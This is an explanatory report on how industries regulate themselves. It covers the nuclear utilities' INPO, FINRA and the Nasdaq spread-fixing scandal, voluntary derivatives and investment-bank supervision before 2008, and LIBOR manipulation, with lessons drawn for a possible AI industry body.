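The industry's performance has improved. The oil spill commission reported that emergency shutdowns had become much rarer and that what it called "collective radiation accident rates" had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. By INPO's account, the median plant at the end of 2024 was available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, a measure known as the capability factor. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows. Setbacks include a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO says it is struggling to meet its goal of halving the number of serious events from the 2021 level.

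*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) makes the fullest argument that INPO deserves much of the credit. Nuclear officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself." The accident showed them that an unsafe utility anywhere threatened the rest, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Rees argues that INPO turned this dependence into shared professional standards, which managers came to regard as obligations to one another. The book draws on well over one hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how the peer pressure worked but cannot establish how much less safe the plants would have been without INPO.

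Nobody has a good way to measure that, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Researchers can't compare members with nonmembers, as they could for Responsible Care. Camacho mentions a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The results of such a model depend on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

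The regulator was changing at the same time. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ran its own inquiry and set up a task force to propose changes to basic safety policy, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The agency later adopted a training rule and, in 2000, a new system of plant oversight. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. As with accident prevention in the chemical industry, the improvements companies were expected to make under self-regulation often paid for themselves.

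INPO's secrecy makes its contribution still harder to judge. It does not publish its grades or inspection reports because it believes plant staff would stop speaking frankly to inspectors if their words could become public. This concern is reasonable, and secrecy probably does make the inspections more candid, but outsiders cannot check whether a plant deserved its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigor and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

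### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the core. The hole was four inches by five and about six inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It went through the carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel liner to hold in the reactor's cooling water. The GAO, the audit agency of Congress, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. The plant stayed shut for two years.

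NRC inspectors found that evidence of the corrosion had existed since at least 1998. Boric acid and particles of corroded metal had clogged filters, and large deposits of acid had built up on the lid. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force concluded the damage was preventable, and that the NRC, the plant and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience from other reactors. The NRC had even allowed the plant to postpone the shutdown planned for inspecting the lid for cracked tubing.

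A central part of INPO's work is teaching plants the lessons of each other's problems, so the task force's finding is hard to reconcile with INPO's reputation. INPO's teams very likely visited Davis-Besse in the four years after the first signs appeared, but their reports are confidential, so it is difficult to know what they noticed. In 2003 INPO began special reviews of leaks and corrosion in reactors of this type.

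Davis-Besse also shows that performance statistics can miss a serious danger. Slow corrosion does not reduce a plant's output or trigger an emergency shutdown until something breaks. Two organizations were inspecting the plant, but that did not provide two reliable chances to catch the corrosion.

### Why the model is hard to copy

INPO has had unusual advantages. In 2011 it dealt with 26 utilities at 66 sites, and it now has 22 members, so the chief executives can all meet in one room. In its early decades most utilities sold power within their own territories and did not compete for customers, so they could help a struggling neighbor without losing business to it. Some utilities now compete, and INPO says they still share safety information, but the habit was well established before they began competing.

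The utilities also had strong reasons to fear each other's mistakes. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to close its reactors. Devanney, who is scathing about the NRC but admires INPO, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realize that the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, had in effect made them insurers of one another. Each utility also needed the NRC's permission to operate, and Peach Bottom had shown how expensive losing that permission was.

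The oil spill commission wanted drillers to create something similar, but saw that it would be harder. Oil companies were more numerous and varied, used more kinds of technology, and worried about revealing trade secrets to competitors or breaking antitrust law. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, and the commission insisted that the oil industry's main trade association should not run the new body, because it had a long record of lobbying against safety rules.

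Even in the nuclear industry, some of these conditions are now weakening. In March 2026 the NRC voted to inspect plants less, cutting resources for safety inspections by about 38 percent and those for security inspections by 50 percent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC expects to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, and it retains its legal powers. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified the cuts partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." But the good record Nieh relies on dates from decades when both organizations inspected more heavily. Some NRC staff and former officials have warned against the cuts.

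New companies are also entering the industry, and they are not required to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, Camacho found only one, Natura Resources, in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. INPO says it is talking to most of the leading newcomers, and one of the nine, Oklo, hopes to join INPO's program soon. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

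## Stockbrokers: a self-regulatory body with legal powers

INPO can suspend a utility, but only the NRC can close its reactors. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, has much more power of its own. It is a nonprofit funded by its members, with powers that come from Congress. It writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business.

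Those powers date from the 1930s. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Stock exchanges already disciplined their own members, and the act kept them in that role under the SEC's supervision. But many brokers traded "over the counter," outside any exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations that would register with the SEC and police their own members, and in 1939 they organized the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

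The state gave up little formal authority, since the SEC can still investigate and punish any broker. But the SEC left most routine policing to NASD and never hired the many inspectors it would otherwise have needed. In a 1996 report on NASD, the SEC defended this arrangement on the usual grounds of expertise and speed, and added that an industry body can enforce ethical standards stricter than the law.

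### How the system works

A firm that wants to trade securities with the American public generally has to join FINRA. Membership was optional under the 1938 law, which gave firms a commercial incentive to join by letting members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. A broker therefore can't free-ride by staying outside, or quit to avoid a penalty, as a chemical company could by leaving its trade association.

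FINRA has to submit its rules to the SEC, which can reject them. Its examiners visit firms and go through their books, and its computers search trading data for signs of manipulation. Most firms accused of a violation settle. If a firm contests the charge, a panel hears the case, normally a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can impose a fine or a suspension, bar an individual from the industry, or expel a firm. The losing side can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

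The SEC can also punish the self-regulator. Until 1975 its main sanction was to cancel an association's or exchange's registration, which was so drastic that the SEC rarely acted. Congress then added milder sanctions, including formal censure, which the SEC used against NASD in 1996.

### How Nasdaq dealers kept trading expensive

NASD both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq had no trading floor. Dealers known as market makers posted two prices for a stock on a computer network, a lower one to buy at and a higher one to sell at. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors and a source of profit for dealers. At the time, dealers quoted most stocks in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

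Suppose the most any dealer will pay for a stock is $20.50, and the least any dealer will sell it for is $20.75. One investor buys 1,000 shares for $20,750 and another sells 1,000 shares for $20,500. The dealers keep the $250 difference. If a dealer instead offers $20.625, the selling investor gets $125 more, and the dealers' profit falls by half.

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, looked at 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no prices ending in an odd number of eighths for 70 of them, including Apple. If dealers quote only in quarters, the inside spread can't fall below 25 cents, and competition should have pushed them to narrow it. Christie and Schultz couldn't explain the pattern by trading volume or the other factors they tested, and they raised the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding.

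The SEC's investigators later worked out the rule dealers were following. A dealer whose own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to change them only in steps of 25 cents. About 78 percent of the more than 1,900 American stocks on Nasdaq's main list priced above $10 traded this way.

Dealers had a strong reason to enforce the rule on each other. A dealer usually filled its customers' orders itself at the best price on the screen, even when a competitor had posted that price. A dealer who offered investors a better price therefore reduced every other dealer's profit but attracted few extra orders. The Justice Department (1996) described how traders telephoned colleagues who had quoted in eighths and told them to correct the price. Some refused to trade with people who persisted, and firms taught new traders that quoting such stocks in eighths was unprofessional.

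This is the same kind of peer pressure that INPO uses on nuclear plant managers, and it seems to have worked at least as well. But nuclear executives want their peers to do better because one utility's carelessness hurts the others, whereas Nasdaq dealers profited when their peers overcharged investors.

The dealers' behavior elsewhere makes an innocent explanation hard to accept. On Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public couldn't see, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks. About 85 percent of their prices there were better than the best price on Nasdaq.

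NASDAQ market makers also changed their behavior soon after newspapers reported the research in May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that spreads in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft immediately fell by nearly half. Apple followed the next trading day. Virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft began using odd eighths at the same time.

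In *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, Benston (2007) questioned whether the dealers had succeeded in raising prices. He re-examined an influential study by Barclay, which had found that spreads fell most sharply for even-eighth stocks when they moved from Nasdaq to another exchange. Benston pointed out that many of the comparison stocks already had a spread of one eighth, the smallest possible, so their spreads could not fall. Once he removed these and a small group of thinly traded stocks with very wide spreads, the pattern disappeared. He also cited several studies in which the sudden narrowing of spreads in May 1994 did not extend to other even-eighth stocks.

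Both sides had ties to the dispute. NASD had hired Benston in 1995 to review the original research, although he wrote this paper independently, and Barclay was an expert witness for investors suing the dealers. The *Journal of Financial Economics* rejected Benston's paper. His criticism mainly concerns how much investors lost. He agreed that some dealers had tried to fix prices, and the SEC had recordings and testimony showing how they did it.

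### What NASD knew

NASD had learned about the practice four years before the newspapers did. In June 1990 its trading committee discussed a letter in which the New York Stock Exchange urged a Nasdaq-listed company to move its listing, arguing that comparable stocks had wider spreads on Nasdaq. One member described an "ethic" against narrowing spreads, and two others said that anyone who tried would get phone calls. NASD lawyers and market surveillance staff were present. The committee decided that the matter was "internal" and that a trade association for traders should deal with it.

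In June 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memo that described the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads. The memo recommended that NASD protect those dealers from harassment. NASD's top managers received it but did not investigate. The next year *Forbes* reported the phone calls, and the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true."

When Christie and Schultz's research came out, NASD publicly denied the problem and sponsored economic research to discredit the findings. The SEC found that NASD sometimes previewed the results with preliminary studies before hiring an outside economist. One contract let NASD pay $1,000 to block publication. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt said NASD had not been blind to what was happening but "simply looked the other way," according to The Spokesman-Review.

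Dealers' control over NASD largely explains this. Brokerage firms had a guaranteed majority on its board, and dealers dominated the committees that supervised trading. Local committees of industry members decided whether NASD's staff could bring a case and then judged it. NASD treated the firms it regulated as customers, and its managers asked those firms to rate individual examiners.

Enforcement was weak in other areas too. Dealers had to report each trade within 90 seconds, but between February and December 1994 they reported at least 3.6 percent of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange.

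NASD was much stricter with firms that the dealers disliked. Some brokers made heavy use of an automatic system for small orders, which forced dealers to honor their posted prices. In New York, a committee of mostly people from dealer firms delayed these brokers' membership applications and imposed restrictions that NASD's rules did not authorize. Because NASD could keep a firm out of the business, its leading members could use it against their competitors. A voluntary association would have had less power to do this.

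The SEC accepted some responsibility. Its 1963 study of the over-the-counter market had described dealers who did not honor their prices, secretly cooperated, and let committees set wide spreads. The SEC had since required more public information about prices and trades, but two university economists and the press, not the SEC, exposed the quoting rule.

### Settlements and reforms

Government agencies and private lawyers imposed nearly all the consequences. In July 1996 the Justice Department sued 24 major dealers and settled with them the same day. The law did not allow the department to seek fines in such a case. The settlement banned the practice, required each firm to record a sample of its traders' phone calls, and allowed government lawyers to arrive unannounced and listen in.

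Three weeks later the SEC censured NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings and promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on market surveillance and enforcement. NASD had already put regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries and given people from outside the industry a majority on its main board. Now it also agreed to use professional hearing officers, stop industry committees from vetoing cases, and build a record that would let investigators trace each order from start to finish.

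In January 1999, the SEC (1999) announced penalties of $26.3 million against 28 firms for misconduct on Nasdaq, and suspended or barred 51 people. CBS News' *$1B Nasdaq Settlement OK'd* reports that 37 brokerages denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $1.03 billion to settle a class action by investors, almost 40 times as much as the SEC's penalties.

The SEC also rewrote the trading rules so that dealers had to show the public better prices, including those they posted on systems such as Instinet. This made the old practice harder to sustain, whether or not NASD punished it. The practice did not disappear completely. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers still used odd price steps more readily when they could quote anonymously, which suggests that they still feared retaliation. In 2005 the SEC published another report criticizing NASD's oversight of Nasdaq.

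### FINRA's record and its critics

According to its *Key Statistics*, FINRA brought 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024 and ordered $75.6 million in fines and repayment of illegal profits, plus $24 million in compensation to customers. It expelled four firms and suspended four others, and it barred 182 individuals and suspended 354. By comparison, the chemical industry's association had expelled nobody from Responsible Care when King and Lenox studied it. The published summary doesn't give the number of examinations, which makes it harder to judge how closely FINRA watches firms it doesn't punish.

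Enforcement has declined on some measures. In 2020, FINRA barred 246 people and brought 808 actions. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which uses a narrower count, found 431 actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. Fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, but only because of one $26 million penalty against the online broker Robinhood, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. These figures don't show whether cases fell because brokers are behaving better or because FINRA is catching less misconduct.

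FINRA's most serious known failures involved two huge frauds that collapsed within months of each other. Allen Stanford's brokerage firm, a FINRA member, sold certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua as part of a fraud of about $7 billion. A committee appointed by FINRA's board reported in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings from several sources between 2003 and 2005 but had not properly investigated, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so within their authority.

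Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, also owned a member firm. FINRA argued that he had run his fraud through an investment advisory business, which it had no power to regulate. The committee accepted that limit but thought examiners had missed chances to ask questions. The SEC did have authority over advisers, and it missed Madoff's fraud despite repeated, detailed warnings. Its staff had also suspected Stanford since 1997. These cases are therefore poor evidence that a government agency would have done better than FINRA, though they show that having two regulators did not protect investors.

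Critics also say that FINRA lets too many offenders stay in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs over misconduct soon found work at other firms. FINRA replies that it prioritizes cases involving repeat offenders. Since 2022 it has also been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside. Both measures are sensible, but neither stops a firm from hiring someone FINRA has punished and allowed to return.

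The criticism that FINRA depends financially on the firms it regulates is harder to test. Brokers can't withhold their fees and stay in business, so they have less financial leverage over FINRA than members have over a voluntary association. Executives at small firms instead complain, in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026), that FINRA targets them because they lack the resources to fight back. FINRA publishes an account of how it uses the money from fines, which makes the spending easier to check, but its own operations benefit from the penalties it imposes. Its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* includes $27.7 million for better examination and enforcement tools.

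### The constitutional challenge

The brokerage firm Alpine Securities has challenged FINRA's right to hold these powers. A FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' assets, including by treating their securities as abandoned and moving them into the firm's own accounts. Alpine also charged customers $1,500 to withdraw a stock certificate, according to AltsWire's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Alpine's Challenge to FINRA's Authority*. FINRA moved to expel the firm, and Alpine sued.

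Alpine argued that FINRA was unconstitutionally structured whether it was private or part of the government. If it was private, Alpine said, it needed more government supervision than it had. If it was part of the government, it had to follow the Constitution's rules on appointing officials, and it didn't.

The argument about private power rests on the private nondelegation doctrine. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that Congress may not give government authority to a private body unless an accountable agency keeps the final power to approve, reject or change what that body does. FINRA usually answers that the SEC reviews its decisions, but an expulsion could take effect before that review, and a brokerage firm that has to close can't easily reopen if it later wins.

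In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed with Alpine on that point and temporarily barred FINRA from expelling it before the SEC could review the case. The court did not decide whether FINRA's officials need government appointments. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because later review could not undo the damage. One judge would have gone further, because the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions.

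Alpine asked the Supreme Court to consider its broader arguments. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) described the organization as "carrying on a centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation." The Court declined to hear the case, so FINRA keeps nearly all its powers, but the larger constitutional question remains open. In June 2026 another appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over a brokerage firm owner who had never registered with it. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that the judges also questioned whether such cases should go before a jury.

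The Alpine ruling makes it difficult to use FINRA as evidence for voluntary self-regulation. FINRA can end a firm's business by expelling it because federal law requires brokers to belong, and the court allowed it to keep that power only if a government agency can review the decision first. A body without statutory power, including one that AI companies might model on FINRA, could expel a company, but the company could keep operating as before. FINRA's hundreds of bars and suspensions are therefore weak evidence of what such a body would achieve. The Nasdaq scandal is more relevant, because a voluntary body's members could also have a shared interest in ignoring a profitable practice, and there might be no agency like the SEC to step in when they did.

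## Investment banks and derivatives before the 2008 crisis

NASD and the SEC supervised brokerage firms but had no authority over other companies in the same corporate group. By the mid-1990s Wall Street's largest firms were using these affiliates to trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In a typical interest rate swap, for example, one party pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that moves with the market.

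Some derivatives trade on exchanges, but most are private contracts. According to GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996), private contracts made up $47.5 trillion of the $55.7 trillion outstanding worldwide in March 1995. These totals count the sums on which payments are calculated, so they greatly overstate the money at risk. Replacing all the private contracts at market prices would have cost about $2.2 trillion.

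### The dealers' promise of 1995

In May 1994 the GAO recommended that Congress put the derivatives affiliates of securities firms and insurance companies under federal regulators. Two disasters then made such a law look more likely. Orange County, California, lost an estimated $1.7 billion on investments made with borrowed money and filed for bankruptcy that December. In February 1995 one trader's losses on futures and options brought down Barings, a British merchant bank.

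The following month six large securities firms, known as the Derivatives Policy Group, said they would voluntarily report to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. They clearly hoped to forestall action in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995). SEC chairman Arthur Levitt, whose agency had helped draft the plan, said he had not sought a law partly because "I would not know precisely what to ask for."

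The firms pledged that every quarter they would report their largest exposures, identifying each customer by a code number, and use their own computer models to estimate how much they could lose. Outside auditors would check whether the firms followed the agreed controls. The firms seem to have kept their word. The GAO found that five of the six had reported every quarter since the start of 1995. The sixth, CS First Boston, sent no reports because the Bank of England already regulated its derivatives affiliate.

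However, the SEC and CFTC could do little with the reports because neither had explicit authority to examine the affiliates, set their capital requirements or order them to change how they operated. The framework also left out much of the market. The GAO listed 15 major American dealers, of which seven were banks and three were insurers or their affiliates. Federal regulators already supervised the banks, but nobody examined the insurers' affiliates or set capital requirements for them, and the 1995 pledge did not cover them. The Los Angeles Times reported that the six firms handled more than 90 percent of the derivatives business, which can only be true of the business done by securities firms.

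In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks and securities firms, which put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly failure. All six members of the Derivatives Policy Group contributed. Five of them had begun reporting their exposures to the SEC and CFTC more than three years earlier, but the fund's lenders had not understood how much it owed to others.

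### How Congress ruled out regulation

Four months earlier, the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, had proposed studying whether private derivatives needed more regulation. Her agency published a list of questions but no draft rules. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Levitt publicly objected the same day.

Opponents of CFTC oversight had a serious legal argument. American law generally required futures to trade on an exchange, and a court could refuse to enforce one that did not. If the CFTC even suggested that swaps were futures, a party losing money on a swap might go to court to escape it, which could throw trillions of dollars of contracts into doubt. But Congress could have removed this danger by declaring existing contracts valid while still leaving a regulator in charge of the market.

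Congress instead barred the CFTC from issuing new rules on the subject for several months, and Born left office in 1999. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which excluded most private derivatives between large companies, financial institutions and wealthy individuals from CFTC regulation. The SEC could pursue fraud involving swaps based on securities but could not require dealers to register or report them. The act also overrode state gambling laws that might otherwise have applied.

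The state gave up powers it had barely used, so daily supervision changed little, but the threat of future rules became much weaker. In models of forestalling, firms regulate themselves because a law might follow if they don't. After 2000, a regulator that disliked what the dealers were doing would have needed a new act of Congress to intervene, so the dealers had much less reason to offer anything more.

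### AIG's credit protection business

The consequences were most expensive at American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers. Its affiliate AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, which work much like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Insurers must set aside reserves against claims on ordinary policies, but no regulator required reserves for these swaps.

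By the end of 2007 the affiliate had sold protection on more than $500 billion of debt. European banks bought most of this protection to reduce their capital requirements, and it caused few losses. The trouble came from roughly $80 billion of protection on bundles of mortgage bonds and similar debt. Many of these contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security if the bonds lost market value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. Both happened in 2008, so AIG could run out of cash long before most of the bonds defaulted.

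On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion. The government recovered all its money and reported a gain of nearly $23 billion, though neither outcome was certain in 2008.

The mortgage contracts would have been much less attractive to AIG if a regulator had required sellers of protection to post cash at the outset. In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC and SEC authority over most of this market, including the power to set such requirements.

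Because AIG owned a small savings bank, however, the federal Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the whole group. The agency set no minimum capital ratio for such groups and judged each one individually, according to GAO's *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009). AIG also lost heavily by lending out securities owned by its life insurance subsidiaries, which state regulators supervised, and investing much of the cash it received in mortgage bonds. Between the rescue and the end of 2008, about $44 billion of government support went to repaying the borrowers of those securities.

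### The SEC's voluntary program for investment banks

No law required an investment bank's parent company to hold a given amount of capital or cash, as the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, explained in May 2008. The SEC could regulate the brokerage firm within the group but not the group as a whole. In 2004 it created the Consolidated Supervised Entities program to close this gap. Five firms joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

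Investment banks that accepted SEC supervision of the whole group could let their brokerage subsidiaries calculate their capital with their own mathematical models, which usually gave a more favorable result than the SEC's standard formula. They also avoided the restrictions that a new European directive threatened to place on American firms without a group-wide supervisor. In return, the parent companies agreed to open their books to the SEC and report regularly. They were expected to hold capital worth at least 10 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and enough cash and easily sold assets to last a year without unsecured borrowing.

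The bargain thus loosened one set of rules and added new supervision, but the supervision was thin. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) counted about 13 people monitoring the firms, in teams of three, and seven inspectors, whose office had no head. The five firms held more than $4 trillion in assets. In March 2007 Cox began moving responsibility for inspections to the division that ran the program. Eighteen months later that division had not completed any. The SEC had also admitted four of the five firms to the program, including Bear Stearns, before finishing their initial inspections.

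### What the SEC saw at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns had concentrated on mortgage securities. Before the firm joined the program, SEC staff knew that its holdings were growing and exceeded its internal limits, but they made no effort to restrain them.

The staff also knew that the firm's risk managers were poorly equipped to question its traders. They specialized in exotic derivatives, while the business increasingly depended on mortgages. They were short of staff, and key people left at critical moments. The people who checked the pricing models sat at the same desk as the traders who used them. An economist working for the Inspector General concluded that a review of the mortgage models, which should have taken place before the subprime crisis began in early 2007, was still unfinished when the firm collapsed. He found no discussion in the SEC's internal memos of the worst danger, which was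 that house prices would fall, mortgages would go bad and nobody would buy mortgage securities.

In the week of March 10, 2008, lenders stopped renewing Bear Stearns's loans, even those backed by good collateral. By the following Sunday, the firm had agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase, with financing from the Federal Reserve. According to the figures it gave the SEC, it had met the program's capital requirements throughout, including that week. It had also raised its cash and other liquid assets from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008.

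The program's designers assumed that a firm with good collateral could always borrow against it. Bear Stearns was less confident, and from late 2006 it arranged secured loans in advance. The SEC Office of Inspector General considered this approach more realistic than the SEC's own stress test. A failing firm could meet the SEC's capital standard, and SEC staff acted as if they could not ask for more capital while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10 percent.

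The Inspector General avoided saying that poor supervision had caused the collapse. SEC officials replied that the whole banking sector had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. Their reply explains the missing scenario better than it explains the unfinished inspections.

Cox blamed the program's legal basis. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (September 26, 2008), he said that "voluntary regulation does not work." He argued that firms could leave whenever they liked, which weakened the SEC's authority over them. By then the program had no firms left to supervise. Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

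His diagnosis is only partly convincing. SEC staff did say that the firms' right to leave caused tension whenever staff wanted tougher requirements. But firms that left would have lost their favorable capital treatment and their standing in Europe, so the SEC had some leverage. The Inspector General's findings suggest that the agency seldom tried to use it.

### Did the 2004 rule let borrowing soar?

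Many accounts of the crisis wrongly claim that the SEC abolished a limit on borrowing in 2004 and that the investment banks promptly went from about $12 of debt per dollar of capital to more than $30. *Reading About the Financial Crisis*, Lo's 2012 review of 21 books, traced the story to an August 2008 article by Lee Pickard, who had run the SEC's market regulation division in the 1970s. *The New York Times* published a similar account that October, and several prominent economists repeated it.

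The capital rule involved two calculations, one of how much capital a brokerage firm needed and the other of how much it had. The old limit on debt, 15 times capital with a warning at 12, was part of the first. It covered only unsecured debt and did not apply to the large brokerage firms, which used an alternative test that required capital equal to at least 2 percent of what their customers owed them. The 2004 amendments left these requirements in place. The SEC had also never limited borrowing by the parent companies, whose leverage ratios were the ones reported in the newspapers.

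The change affected the second calculation, the "haircut" that a brokerage firm subtracts from its capital in case it must sell its holdings at a loss. Suppose a firm has $10 billion before haircuts. If the standard formula subtracts $4 billion and the firm's own model subtracts $2.5 billion, switching to its own model raises its official capital from $6 billion to $7.5 billion without any new investment. The firm could then take on larger positions.

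SEC staff told the GAO that the firms generally did not do this. Officials at one of the firms said that its haircuts did fall but that market conditions and business opportunities probably drove its later borrowing. Both had an interest in saying so, but the firms' annual reports support them on the main point. The GAO used those reports to calculate total assets per dollar of shareholders' equity:

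| Year | Goldman Sachs | Lehman Brothers | Merrill Lynch | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 34.5 | 28.4 | 30.9 | 22.5 |
| 2003 | 18.7 | 23.7 | 17.2 | 24.2 |
| 2006 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 31.7 |
| 2007 | 26.2 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

At a leverage ratio of 33, a 3 percent fall in the value of the assets wipes out the owners' stake. Three of the four firms had higher ratios in 1998, six years before the rule, than in 2006. The GAO stressed this comparison, which somewhat favors the SEC, because by 2007 Lehman and Merrill had slightly passed their 1998 levels. All four ratios rose after 2003, and Merrill's nearly doubled. The SEC can fairly be criticized for never imposing a cap as it watched this happen with new access to the firms' books, but it did not cause the rise by removing one.

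### Regulated banks failed too

Defenders of self-regulation can point out that statutory oversight did not save the commercial banks. Cox told Congress in September 2008 that firms in every regulated sector had suffered, and that the SEC's program measured capital and liquidity with methods borrowed from commercial banking. IndyMac and Washington Mutual, two large mortgage lenders that failed that year, were both federally regulated. The GAO found that large banks generally held more capital than the rules required before the crisis, but the rules understated the risk of some mortgage securities, so several banks still ran short of capital.

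Regulators also left existing powers unused. Congress had authorized the Federal Reserve in 1994 to ban unfair mortgage practices by any lender, but the Fed did not issue broad rules until July 2008. The national commission that investigated the crisis split over how much blame deregulation deserved. Its majority called the 2000 derivatives law a turning point, while three dissenting members noted that banks had failed in European countries with quite different rules.

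Cheap credit, careless lending and a widespread belief that house prices would not fall across the country affected regulated and unregulated firms alike. This is a good reason to doubt that more oversight would have prevented the crisis.

Within about six months in 2008, all five investment banks in the SEC's voluntary supervision program had failed, sold themselves or become bank holding companies for protection. Most commercial banks survived, many with government help. Part of the difference was that investment banks had no insured deposits to fall back on. But the law also gave regulators a way to close a failing commercial bank and protect its depositors, and Washington Mutual's branches opened as usual the morning after it failed. No agency had comparable power over the parent company of Bear Stearns or AIG, so officials had to improvise rescues over a few days.

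### How bankers manipulated LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) is a better test of self-regulation, because the industry's own body was supposed to prevent the misconduct that occurred. LIBOR was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on it, including swaps, company loans and American mortgages. The British Bankers' Association, a trade group, had run it since 1986. The British government did not replace an existing law with this arrangement, but it left control of the rate to the banks. Unlike FINRA, the association had no legal powers and no public agency reviewing its decisions.

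Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it believed it could borrow. The association's agent threw out the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest. This was supposed to stop any single bank from distorting the result, but it only limited the distortion.

Suppose the honest submissions from a panel of eight banks are 2.50, 2.51, 2.52, 2.53, 2.54, 2.55, 2.56 and 2.57 percent. Without the two highest and two lowest, the average is 2.535 percent. If the bank that should have submitted 2.55 submits 2.40 instead, its false figure is among the two lowest and drops out, but 2.51 replaces 2.55 in the middle group and the average falls to 2.525 percent.

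If LIBOR fell by a hundredth of a percentage point, a bank that pays LIBOR on $50 billion of swaps would save $5 million a year, or $1.25 million on one three-month payment. Submitting 1 percent instead of 2.40 would save it nothing more, because trimming discards the lowest submissions. It could save more by persuading the bank at 2.54 to submit 2.40 as well, which would lower the average to 2.515. A real panel was usually larger, so one bank had less effect, but traders at several banks did ask colleagues and competitors for helpful submissions.

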